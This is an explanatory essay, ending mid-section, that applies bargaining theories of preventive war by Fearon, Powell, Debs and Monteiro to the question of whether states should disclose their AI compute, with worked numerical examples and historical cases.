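# Transparency, Shifting Power and Preventive War, and What the Theory Implies for Disclosing AI Compute

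## Preventive war and the puzzle of why states fight

A state that tells its rival how much computing power it has for artificial intelligence (AI) could make war between them less likely or more likely. This computing power, usually called compute, consists of the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems. Disclosing it could calm a rival that had imagined something worse, but it could also confirm that the disclosing state is about to pull ahead, which would give the rival a reason to attack while it still can. Scholars of international relations have long studied how states react to a rival's growing armies, railways and nuclear programs, and they disagree about whether openness keeps the peace.

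The problem involves two states. The target, T, may be investing in new capabilities, and the deterrer, D, watches and must decide whether to attack first. The names and letters come from *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), a study of power shifts and war.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is an attack that aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the logic as "better now than later". A state (D) expects its relative power to fall, fears the consequences and prefers to fight while it can still reduce the capabilities of its rival (T). D need not expect an invasion, because the consequences Levy lists also include weaker bargaining leverage, a rival whose demands keep growing and a later war under worse conditions.

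A state preempts, by contrast, when it believes the other side is about to attack and it wants the advantage of moving first. Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention partly by motive. A state that preempts does not want war but sees no choice, while a state that chooses preventive war wants to fight soon because it expects worse odds later. Even a state that wants war may not strike first. Levy's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders, on the historian Fritz Fischer's contested reading, wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

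Writers on AI do not always distinguish preventive from preemptive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence. By Levy's definitions, an attack to keep a rival from developing it would be preventive, unless the attacker also thought the rival was about to strike. The distinction affects what disclosure can achieve, because proof that T is not preparing an attack this month removes D's reason to preempt but not its reason for preventive war.

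Levy counts limited strikes as preventive attacks, and he thinks a modest shift in power is most likely to provoke one when it carries the rival across an important military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest case, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Other thresholds can have the same effect. In 1904 Japan feared the jump in Russian strength in East Asia that would follow the completion of the trans-Siberian railway. A state considering a limited strike has to estimate how much damage it will do, how the rival will respond and how quickly the rival could rebuild. Levy notes that the gain may be too brief to justify the risk if rebuilding would take only a few years.

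Most declining states do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger when the coming shift is large, fast and permanent, and weaker when the declining state can find allies, rearm or revive its economy. He knows of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause, so he prefers to treat prevention as a strategy rather than a type of war. His earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), traces the motive to leaders' perceptions that a rising adversary is gaining on them. Disclosure can change those perceptions in either direction.

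### Why war needs an explanation at all

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that fear of decline is not enough to explain preventive war. War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this before they start. They could avoid these losses by adopting at the outset whatever settlement the fighting would produce. The rising state should be especially willing to offer concessions, because it should not want a war while it is still weak. Anyone who wants to explain a war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from such a deal. Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational, and that some profit from wars while their citizens bear the losses, but he sets those cases aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

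His illustration is a dispute over $100. Two players can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Many splits would leave both players with more than $30, and any of these is better for both than a fight.

The general version replaces the money with a prize worth 1, which could be territory or influence. If p is the probability that T wins a war, T's war payoff is p minus T's cost of fighting, and T will accept any share larger than that. D's war payoff is (1 − p) minus D's cost of fighting, so D will agree to any share for T smaller than p plus D's cost. The bargaining range between these two limits is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever war is costly.

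Suppose that the prize is worth 1, that T would win a war with probability 0.4, and that war would cost each side 0.1. T's war payoff is then 0.3 and D's is 0.5. Debs and Monteiro write these payoffs as wT(0) and wD(0), where the zero means that T has not yet acquired any new capability. The cost of preventive war is c = 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and both states prefer any split that gives T between 0.3 and 0.5 to war. Where they settle within that range depends on their bargaining power. Debs and Monteiro let D make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. T accepts anything at least as good as war, so D offers 0.3 and keeps 0.7.

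Fearon measures the cost of war, c, relative to what each side could gain, so the same destruction produces a smaller c when the prize is more valuable. In a contest over something both governments regard as decisive, c would be small and the bargaining range narrow, even if the war were terrible.

Two of the three assumptions behind Fearon's result are that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, and that the prize is divisible. Divisibility looks doubtful when the dispute is over who will sit on a throne. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or link one issue to another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He accepts that indivisibility could logically be a third explanation for war, but he suspects that domestic politics, rather than the issue itself, usually prevents the compromise.

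The remaining assumption, that leaders do not like to gamble on war, is harder to defend for preventive war. Levy cites psychological evidence that people accept more risk when they face losses, and a declining state faces losses by definition. A bargaining range may therefore be less certain to exist in the situation that produces preventive motives than in general.

### Information problems

An information problem exists when one side does not know something that bears on the bargain, such as the other's strength, resolve or investments. Suppose T comes to believe it would win with probability 0.65 rather than 0.4. It now expects 0.55 from war, while D still expects 0.5. These add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both.

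Ignorance alone does not explain war, however, because states can share what they know. Two rational governments that did so would reach the same estimate of how a war would go and see the bargains open to them. But Fearon argues that each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows to get a better deal.

In the baseline example, suppose D thinks there is a 90 percent chance that T's war payoff is 0.3 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.35 because T would lose less by fighting. If D offers 0.35, T accepts in either case and D keeps 0.65. If D offers 0.3, T accepts if its war payoff is 0.3, leaving D with 0.7, but fights if its payoff is 0.35, leaving D with 0.5. The lower offer gives D an average of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is more than 0.65, so D does better by making it and running a 10 percent risk of war.

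D has no reason to believe T if T announces that it is the tougher kind, because T would gain from saying so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself leave a state worse off, and the state making the demand does not choose at random, announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Actions that a less resolute state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, are more convincing, in some cases because they create a real danger of war.

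States also hide their strength, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew much more than Russia did about how far its own army had improved. Japan could not simply correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have had no reason to trust a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government that declares its compute faces similar problems, since the rival may doubt the figures and may also find a military use for them.

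It is less clear how often secrecy about strength causes wars. If it were a common cause, we would expect leaders in a crisis to lower their estimate of their chances of winning when a supposedly weak rival refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve. He suggests that disagreements about power may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from private information. If so, accurate figures would help less than the model implies, because two governments could look at the same figures and still disagree about who would win.

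### Commitment problems

A commitment problem exists when a state cannot bind itself now not to seek or use greater power later. Both sides may know everything relevant and want to avoid war, yet fail to reach a deal because one of them would later have reason to break it and no authority above states could enforce it. Political scientists call the absence of such an authority anarchy and often cite it as a cause of war. Fearon thinks the usual argument is incomplete because anarchy leaves states free to fight but does not explain why they would choose something so costly. Anarchy causes war when it makes a particular bargain unenforceable.

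Fearon gives Finland's 1939 war with the Soviet Union as one example. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks both governments might have preferred a limited transfer to the war that followed, had Stalin been able to guarantee that he would ask for nothing else. Private information also complicated the negotiations, but even a complete inventory of the Soviet army would not have assured the Finns that Stalin would stop at the islands.

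Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. D attacks because T cannot credibly promise to forgo the better terms that its future strength will let it demand. This can happen even when both sides see the shift in power coming. A large advantage to striking first can also make peace unenforceable. In Debs and Monteiro's case, D faces both a commitment problem and an information problem, because T can neither credibly promise not to build new capabilities nor reliably show that it hasn't built them.

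Historical cases tend to involve both private information and fear of a shift in power. In 1904 Japan knew things about its army that Russia did not, and it also feared what Russia could do once the railway was finished. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war alone. This complicates any argument for disclosure. If D underestimates T, a full account of T's forces could persuade D to make a better offer, but it could also show D that its own position will soon be much worse.

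Even a correct diagnosis would not let anyone predict a particular war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is close to explaining the result of a coin toss. The bargaining account is better suited to studying whether a policy raises or lowers the risk of war.

### What a state can be transparent about

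Transparency can concern how much of a capability a state has, what it is doing with it, or what it intends. For an army, that means how many divisions there are, whether they are exercising or deploying, and whether the government plans to attack. For compute, a state could disclose how many chips and data centers it has, whether they are serving ordinary customers or training a much more capable system, and what it plans to do with that system.

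Knowing one of these does not reveal the others. A rival can know the size of a data center without knowing what runs inside it, and the same system might have commercial or military uses. Intentions are the hardest to disclose, because a peaceful government and an aggressive one would make the same reassuring statement. Intentions can also change after T becomes stronger.

The main models of transparency and war differ in what they assume is hidden. In Fearon's model of preventive war, nothing is hidden. Both states know the present balance, the future balance and each other's motives, and war can still break out. In the model of Debs and Monteiro, D knows how strong T is now and how much an investment would add, but it may fail to detect whether T has made the investment. When mutual optimism leads to war, the hidden fact is usually present strength. A count of chips most directly measures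 how much compute a state has. Whether it would also reveal a dangerous investment depends on whether the danger lies in acquiring the chips or in how T uses them.

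## Power shifts that everyone can see coming

Some changes in relative power are exogenous, meaning they do not depend on a choice that a rival could deter. The usual example is general economic growth, which gives a state more to spend on its armed forces whether or not it plans to use them. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro considers large exogenous shifts rare and traces most other large shifts to military investments. Exogenous shifts are still the clearest case of openness failing to keep the peace.

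### When a declining state attacks

Suppose D and T bargain over the same prize twice, once now and once after T has grown stronger. In the baseline example, T's war payoff is 0.3 and D's is 0.5, so fighting now would leave them with 0.2 less in total than a peaceful split. Both know that T's war payoff will rise to 0.8 by the next period. Both value a payoff in the next period at 80 percent of the same payoff today, so their discount factor, δ, is 0.8.

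If D keeps the peace, it can offer T 0.3 today and keep 0.7. In the next period it will have to offer 0.8 and will keep only 0.2. If D attacks, it gets just 0.5 today, but suppose that the war stops T's growth. D can then offer 0.3 again in the next period and keep 0.7. D's totals are:

- Peace: 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.86
- War: 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06

D therefore attacks. In general, with wT(1) as T's war payoff after the shift, D prefers war when

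wD(0) + δ[1 − wT(0)] > [1 − wT(0)] + δ[1 − wT(1)],

which rearranges to

δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] > 1 − wT(0) − wD(0).

The left side is the discounted shift in power, E, and the right side is the cost of preventive war, c. Here E = 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4, which exceeds c = 0.2, although neither state has hidden anything from the other.

T also loses from this war. It would get 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.94 from peace but gets only 0.54 from war. T would be willing to promise to take only 0.5 in the next period, which would give D 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.10, more than D can get by fighting. But once T can get 0.8 from a war, it will have no reason to accept 0.5. D foresees this, so it does not believe the promise.

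T could try to compensate D in advance by accepting less than 0.3 today. This would work if there were only two periods. T could hand over the whole prize now, giving D 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.16, and still do better than it would in a war. Advance compensation fails when T's new strength lasts, because at a discount factor of 0.8, all later periods together are worth four times as much as the present one. D would get 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.3 from war but only 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 from peace, even if T gave up everything today.

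Fearon models this lasting shift. He lets the rising state make the demands, and he allows it to ask for nothing in the first period. If T's chance of winning a war will rise from p1 to p2 and then stay there, and a war would cost D an amount cD, D attacks when

δp2 − p1 > cD(1 − δ)².

In the example, T's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.9. With cD = 0.1, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.004. D also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than give in to T's larger demands. If it could, T would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and D would not need to attack now.

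In Fearon's account, D fears the peace it will have to accept once T is strong. He gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on its oil. German and Austrian leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise was not worth proposing because Austria would have had to put up with a somewhat bolder policy once Russia was stronger. Other writers put more weight on fear of a later attack. *Putin's Preventive War*, which applies the preventive logic to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, counts both a later war on worse terms and later coercion among the declining state's worries.

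### Powell's general condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism can produce coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. In each case two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits, and the share that each could lock in changes over time. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting.

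In the example with a lasting shift, the whole stream is worth 5. T could lock in 1.5 by fighting now and D could lock in 3.3, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. From the next period on, T could lock in 4, which is worth 3.2 today. The shift is therefore 3.2 − 1.5 = 1.7, far more than the surplus.

The result depends on how long the damage from war lasts. In Fearon's model, each side suffers the damage only once, so if D cares enough about the future, it will fight to prevent even a fairly small permanent loss. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the benefits in every later period too. When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, D then attacks only if T's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). The rise has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and no rise is large enough if war would destroy half.

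A declining state that expects to win quickly and with few losses has a smaller c, so a smaller shift is enough to provoke it. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, finds a pattern consistent with this in twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war is likely when the declining state has a maneuver strategy, which aims to win fast by outmaneuvering the enemy's army, and that the shift passes peacefully when it has an attrition strategy, which relies on wearing the enemy down. Twelve cases are too few to rule out other explanations for the correlation.

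Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. D may be able to deter T forever, but only by spending heavily on its forces every year, and it may prefer a war that would end the expense. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to maintain its lead indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

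### What more information would change

Suppose D is no longer certain that T will grow, and instead sees a 40 percent chance that T will rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and a 60 percent chance that it will stay at 0.3. In the two-period version, E, the shift that D expects, is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is less than the 0.2 that would be lost in a war, so D keeps the peace. If T proves that it is going to grow, E rises to 0.4 and D attacks. Full disclosure therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 40 percent.

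The effect reverses if D starts out believing that T is more likely to grow. At a 60 percent chance of growth, the expected shift is worth 0.24, so D attacks without knowing whether T is growing. Disclosure would prevent that war whenever T was not growing, lowering the risk of war from 100 to 60 percent. Whether disclosure helps in this example therefore depends on what D already believes, and it never protects a T that is about to grow.

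Powell reads the approach of the Second World War in Europe similarly, although Britain was learning more about Germany's aims than its strength. In models where missing information is the only problem, a state that learns exactly what its rival demands always prefers to concede it, because war would be worse. British leaders in the 1930s did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went and made a series of concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became more confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy, and this better information brought Britain closer to fighting. Powell acknowledges that this reading rests on a counterfactual judgment, since Hitler was also unsure whether Britain would stand firm over Poland.

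### How fast the shift comes

T's war payoff might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in one period or over five. Suppose it rises by 0.1 in each of five periods while D's falls by the same amount, so c stays at 0.2. Suppose also that a war cancels only the next step and T returns to its original path a period later. The war then saves D 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, well below the war's cost. The same is true at every later step, so D never attacks, even though it ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift.

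In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher gives the rise of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s as an example of mild, gradual power shifts. Their economies were growing fast relative to the American one, and the United States never regarded them as security threats. But both were American allies, and neither chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of a shift's speed alone.

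Krainin (2015) shows that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they are persistent, because D may be able to prevent more than one step. Suppose that a war now would hold T at 0.3 through all five periods. With the bargain in each period still following that period's balance of power, D would avoid these losses:

| Period | T's war payoff without a war | D's loss compared with today | Value of that loss today |
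|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.164 |

The losses add up to about 0.69, more than three times c. Those in the first two periods alone come to 0.208, which is already enough to justify war, so the result depends heavily on how quickly T could rebuild. Krainin also finds that a shift may lead to war only after a delay, so a few years of calm do not prove that D has accepted its decline.

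Slow growth still has an advantage, because it gives T more time to compensate D. Suppose T's strength stays at 0.8 after the fifth step, and T takes nothing now or in the first period, then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the next three, and 0.8 from the fifth on. D's total from peace is then 3.4, slightly more than the 3.3 it would get from war, and neither state would gain by fighting at any stage. When the whole shift came at once, D got only 1.8 even if T conceded as much as possible in advance. A real government would find it hard to give up its entire share for two periods, but the example shows why a sudden shift is harder to settle peacefully than a slow one of the same size.

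### Bargaining over the sources of power

States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as territory that has factories or is easy to defend. Each concession then strengthens the other side for the next round of bargaining. One might expect D to refuse the first small demand and fight, since conceding would only bring more demands.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, finds that a foreseeable shift in power need not lead to war. In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the territory each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. As long as small transfers change that chance only slightly, the state making demands can always ask for a transfer small enough that the other will accept it. The weaker state gets another period of peace in return for a slightly worse position. Fearon compares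 the result to "salami tactics", in which one side takes what it wants a little at a time.

Peace of this kind can be very bad for the state that keeps conceding. If extra territory adds a lot to military strength, the smaller state may shrink until it almost or entirely disappears, but if territory adds little, the concessions lead to a stable division.

War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a jump in military strength, for example when one state gains a foothold across a river or mountain range. In Fearon's model a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient. But Powell finds that when war does lasting damage, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), as with any other shift. A similar problem would arise over compute if a little more of it suddenly became much more valuable.

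If power is open to negotiation, T can make its promises believable. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid an attack. In his model, two states divide both the prize and the resources that determine their odds of winning a war. He proves that they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The proof also assumes that small transfers of resources have small effects on those odds.

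In the two-period example, D has no reason to attack if E is at most 0.2, which holds as long as T's war payoff rises no higher than 0.3 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.55. If T limited itself to 0.55, it would get 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.74 in total, compared with 0.54 from war. A weaker T would get less by fighting, so this limit, unlike a promise to take only half the prize, does not depend on T's future goodwill.

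T can lower E by growing more slowly, or by sharing the new capability so that D grows too. European diplomats once followed a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Fearon interprets this as a way to reduce the rivals' motive for preventive war. Chadefaux's examples include the pooling of coal and steel in western Europe, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the French decision on July 30, 1914, to pull troops back 10 kilometers from the German border. War followed the French withdrawal within days, which shows that a partial concession may achieve little when other causes of war remain.

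A government does not change E just by declaring its AI compute. An agreement to build more slowly, or to give rivals access to some of the capacity, could reduce E, and declarations might then help each side check that the other was complying.

Such agreements are often hard to reach. Chadefaux names third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility as obstacles. For instance, a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another, and its leaders may lose office for weakening it. Bargaining can also fail if one state values the future more than the other.

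### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, an older body of work, covers the same shifts over decades. A. F. K. Organski introduced it in *World Politics* (1958), which describes international politics as a hierarchy with one dominant state at the top. Industrialization lets some states grow faster than others, and the danger of a major war is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant state. According to the theory, peace lasts when the states satisfied with that order are clearly more powerful than those that are not.

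The bargaining models do not give parity this special role. In them, a shift can make D attack long before T catches up. Fearon's work on territory even suggests a reason war might be more likely when power is out of balance. Krainin's result brings the two approaches closer, since it lets bargaining models explain how a slow rise over many years could end in war.

They still disagree about who starts the war. Organski expected the weaker, dissatisfied challenger to attack, while the preventive logic points to the declining state. A rising state has no obvious reason to attack early, since waiting would improve its odds. Formal models have not settled the question, partly because some have the answer built into their assumptions. Fearon observes that a 1992 model by Kim and Morrow lets the declining state fight only if the rising one challenges it, which rules out preventive war.

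History is ambiguous too. Germany in 1914 was a rising challenger to Britain but also feared falling behind Russia, so the case can support either the view that rising states start these wars or the view that declining states do. If declining states start them, disclosing evidence of T's growth is dangerous because it gives D a reason to act. But the same evidence might restrain a rising T that had overestimated how far it had caught up.

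## Hidden military investment as a cause of preventive war

A shift in power that everyone can see coming may cause a war if T cannot stop growing, but the same shift can end in peace if T has to choose to grow. In the two-period example, the shift was worth E = 0.4, a war would waste only c = 0.2, and D attacked although both states knew everything. Now suppose that T's rise depends on a weapons program that D can see from the start. T will expect an attack before the weapons are ready, so it will not begin the program. Debs and Monteiro build their theory of preventive war on this difference, and argue that the danger comes from investments that D might fail to detect.

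### Do states choose their own rise?

The theory matters most if large, fast shifts in power usually result from a state's decision to invest in military capabilities. Debs and Monteiro hold that most of them do, and call such shifts endogenous.

Researchers could test this claim with the National Material Capabilities data, which cover six things for every state and year: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. They often convert a state's figures into shares of the world total and average them into one score, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2026), power has too many dimensions for any such measure to be straightforward. Comparing the military and economic parts separately would avoid the averaging, but each part has its own problems.

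Mobilization is one of them. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the personnel figure counts active troops on January 1 and excludes reserves. If a state with 200,000 regular soldiers and 800,000 trained reservists called up the reservists and kept them in uniform through the next January 1, its personnel figure would rise fivefold. The state would be readier to fight, but it could have raised a million soldiers all along. A rival might well see the mobilization as a reason for a preemptive attack, but mobilizing has little in common with a program that takes years to produce a new weapon.

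Demobilization also changes the figures. Suppose two powers end a war with a million soldiers each, and one of them sends 400,000 home. The other's share of their combined forces rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, although it has recruited nobody. Looking only at peacetime years would not solve this, because armies often shrink after the war has ended.

Military spending can jump for similar reasons. The Correlates of War Project counts war credits and special funds as military spending, such as those that governments voted while mobilizing before the two world wars, and the loans that Prussia took out before the Franco-Prussian War. Some peacetime jumps in spending may therefore reflect a war that governments already expected. The project also converts spending from before 1914 into British pounds and later spending into US dollars. It smooths some of the swings in exchange rates, but a falling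 currency can still look like a cut in military spending.

An error in a single military figure can also change a country's CINC score greatly. The Correlates of War Project reports in the notes to its *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* that one mistyped troop figure for Russia in 2000 had raised the country's score from 0.05 to 0.11. The project has since corrected the mistake.

The economic and demographic measures have the opposite weakness, because they can hide abrupt changes. Most countries hold a census about every ten years, and the project often fills gaps by assuming steady change between the known figures, so the resulting population series will rarely jump. Year-to-year comparisons also miss growth that adds up. If one economy grows by 7 percent a year and another by 2 percent, the ratio between them changes by only about 5 percent a year but by about 61 percent over a decade.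 Krainin's work suggests that such a persistent rise can be dangerous too.

These data would therefore tend to make fast shifts in power look military even if new military investment were not the usual cause. Mobilization can sharply raise troop numbers and budgets within a year, while population figures usually can't change that fast. A fair test would have to leave out the years just before and after major wars, and measure changes over a decade as well as a single year.

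The data also miss the kind of investment that matters most for the theory. The Correlates of War Project set out to measure general capabilities, not to find the best predictor of success in war. Troop numbers and budgets do not directly measure what weapons can do, so a fairly cheap nuclear program might barely show up. Kocher gives the example of Iran, which is not rising economically relative to the United States and may be declining. Nuclear weapons would still transform the relationship by making Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time. Examples like this are a better argument than the capability data for treating the most dangerous shifts in power as choices.

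### The two-period game

The game has the same two periods, the same prize and the same offers as the model of a visible shift, but T now decides whether the shift will happen:

1. T decides whether to invest in a new capability, which costs it k. D does not observe the decision directly.
2. If T has invested, D receives evidence of it with probability ps, the signal quality. If T has not invested, D receives no evidence.
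3. D either attacks or offers T a share of the prize.
4. In the second period, T has the new capability if it invested and D did not attack. D then makes another offer, which has to match whatever T could now get by fighting.

The delay between steps 1 and 4 is essential because it gives D time to attack before the investment produces a new capability. If the capability arrived at once, D could not threaten to stop it, and perfect information about it would come too late. Nuclear weapons fit the assumption well, since a state can need many years to build the facilities and train the people. The political scientist David Lake, replying to the article on the blog Duck of Minerva, identifies the delay as the model's key innovation.

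In the model, D may miss a real program, but it never sees evidence of one that does not exist. Any mistaken preventive war, meaning one against a state that was not making the feared investment, must therefore begin without evidence. D attacks because it still fears a hidden investment after finding nothing.

Suppose that the investment costs T k = 0.1 and would raise its war payoff from 0.3 to 0.8, as in the earlier example. The totals over both periods are then:

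| | D keeps the peace | D attacks |
|---|---|---|
| T does not invest | T gets 0.54, D gets 1.26 | T gets 0.54, D gets 1.06 |
| T invests | T gets 0.84, D gets 0.86 | T gets 0.44, D gets 1.06 |

D's best outcome is peace with a T that has not invested. D would lose c = 0.2 by attacking such a state. If T has invested, D gets 0.20 more by attacking than by waiting, because it would lose E = 0.4 in the second period if it waited and only 0.2 if it attacked.

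If T has not invested, it gets 0.54 whether or not D attacks, because D never offers T more than T could get from a war. An attack makes T worse off only if T has already spent 0.1 on the new capability. D's threat therefore works only by making the investment a waste of money. A real government usually has more to lose from an attack, including its hold on office, so the model may understate how strongly the threat would discourage investment.

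### When D can see the investment

Suppose ps = 1, so D always detects an investment. If T invests, D can get 1.06 by attacking or 0.86 by waiting, so D attacks and T gets 0.44. T does better by not investing, which gives it 0.54. D then sees that there is no program and does not attack, which gives D 1.26.

The threat is credible because D would prefer a war to living with a stronger T. D has the same preference when T's growth is exogenous, but then the threat cannot prevent war because T cannot choose to stay weak. When T can choose, it stays weak, and the war that was otherwise certain does not happen. D gets all of the benefit from avoiding war, while T gets 0.54, the same as it got from the war over a shift it could not avoid.

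Debs and Monteiro prove that peace also holds in two situations however good or bad D's information is. In one, E is no larger than k, which means the new capability would cost T at least as much as T could gain from it, so T does not invest even if nobody is watching. In the baseline example, this would happen if the program cost 0.4 or more.

Peace also holds if E is no larger than c, because D would lose more from the war than from the shift in power. Suppose the program still costs 0.1 but a war would cost each state 0.25 rather than 0.1. The cost of preventive war would then be c = 0.5. With E still at 0.4, D would rather accept a stronger T than attack. T knows this, so it invests openly and with certainty. There is no war, but D gets a worse deal in the second period.

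Peace under full transparency can therefore mean either that T chose not to invest or that D tolerated the investment. Kocher applies the model to a possible Chinese attempt to build a navy with global reach. Such a navy would be easy to observe and would take decades to yield benefits, so he expects the United States to be able to deter China from building it. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could be so destructive that E would be smaller than c. In that case, the model predicts that China would build the navy openly and the United States would tolerate it.

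Kocher concludes from the model that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. This claim is too general. The result applies to investments that D can fully observe and that take time to pay off, and Fearon's model still produces wars over growth that nobody chose. Even when investment is hidden, it leads to war only because T cannot commit to not using its new strength. Monteiro more cautiously describes the argument as limiting the role of commitment problems and giving more weight to imperfect information.

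### When T may escape detection

If D attacks only when it has evidence, T can gamble on not getting caught. An undetected investment brings T a gain of E, and a detected one brings it nothing. Its expected gain is (1 − ps)E, for which it has to pay k. The gamble is not worth taking when

(1 − ps)E ≤ k.

Debs and Monteiro call the signal sufficiently informative when this condition holds. In the example, (1 − ps) × 0.4 is no more than 0.1 once ps reaches 0.75. D can therefore deter T without detecting every program. At a detection rate of 80 percent, T would give up 0.1 for an expected gain of 0.08, so it would not invest. D could then safely keep the peace whenever it detected no program.

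At a detection rate of 50 percent, T would be paying 0.1 for an expected gain of 0.2, and no predictable behavior is stable:

- If D never attacks without evidence, T will invest.
- If T is certain to invest, D will attack even without evidence.
- If D always attacks, T has no reason to invest.
- If T never invests, D has no reason to attack, and T is tempted to invest again.

In the only equilibrium, both states are unpredictable. T invests with probability q, and D keeps the peace with probability r when it has seen no evidence. Each probability must leave the other state indifferent between its two options, because a state that strictly preferred one would always choose it.

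For T to be indifferent, its expected gain from investing must equal the cost. T gains E only if D misses the program and then also decides not to attack on suspicion, so (1 − ps)rE = k. This gives

r = k/[(1 − ps)E].

D attacks on suspicion just often enough that T expects neither to gain nor to lose by investing. If the new capability is more valuable or easier to hide, investing is more tempting, so D has to attack more often.

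For D to be indifferent, the expected benefit of attacking without evidence must equal its cost. The chance that T has invested although D has seen nothing is q(1 − ps)/(1 − q·ps). Here q(1 − ps) is the probability that T invests and escapes detection, and 1 − q·ps is the total probability that D sees nothing. The attack prevents a loss of E if T has invested, and it costs c either way, so D is indifferent when this chance equals c/E. Solving for q gives

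q = 1/[ps + (1 − ps)E/c].

T invests just often enough that D cannot tell whether an attack on suspicion would be worthwhile. In the example, c/E is 0.5, so if D has seen no sign of a program, it still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that T has a hidden one. This is true at any detection rate in this range.

Peace requires both that D see no evidence and that it then decide not to attack. The probability of this is (1 − q·ps)r, so the probability of war is

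1 − k/[ps·c + (1 − ps)E].

In 60 hypothetical disputes with a detection rate of 50 percent and the example's other numbers, T invests in 40. D detects 20 of these programs and attacks. In the other 40 disputes D has no evidence, although T has invested in 20 of them. D attacks in half of these 40, and T has a hidden program in 10 of those cases and no program in the other 10. Of the 40 wars in total, 10 are therefore mistaken. The remaining 20 disputes end in peace, although T has a hidden program in 10 of them.

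Debs and Monteiro use this result to explain why a powerful state might attack a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence, and their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. D knows that T might have invested precisely because detection is unreliable, so it is not confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of guilt. Its reasoning is correct given what it knows, even when the war turns out to be mistaken.

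### Why a costlier program may not discourage T

The probabilities q and r can be read as each state's uncertainty about the other, rather than as literal coin tosses, since neither state knows all the considerations that will determine the other's decision. Even on this reading, it is odd that q, T's chance of investing, depends on D's cost of war but not on k, T's own cost of investing.

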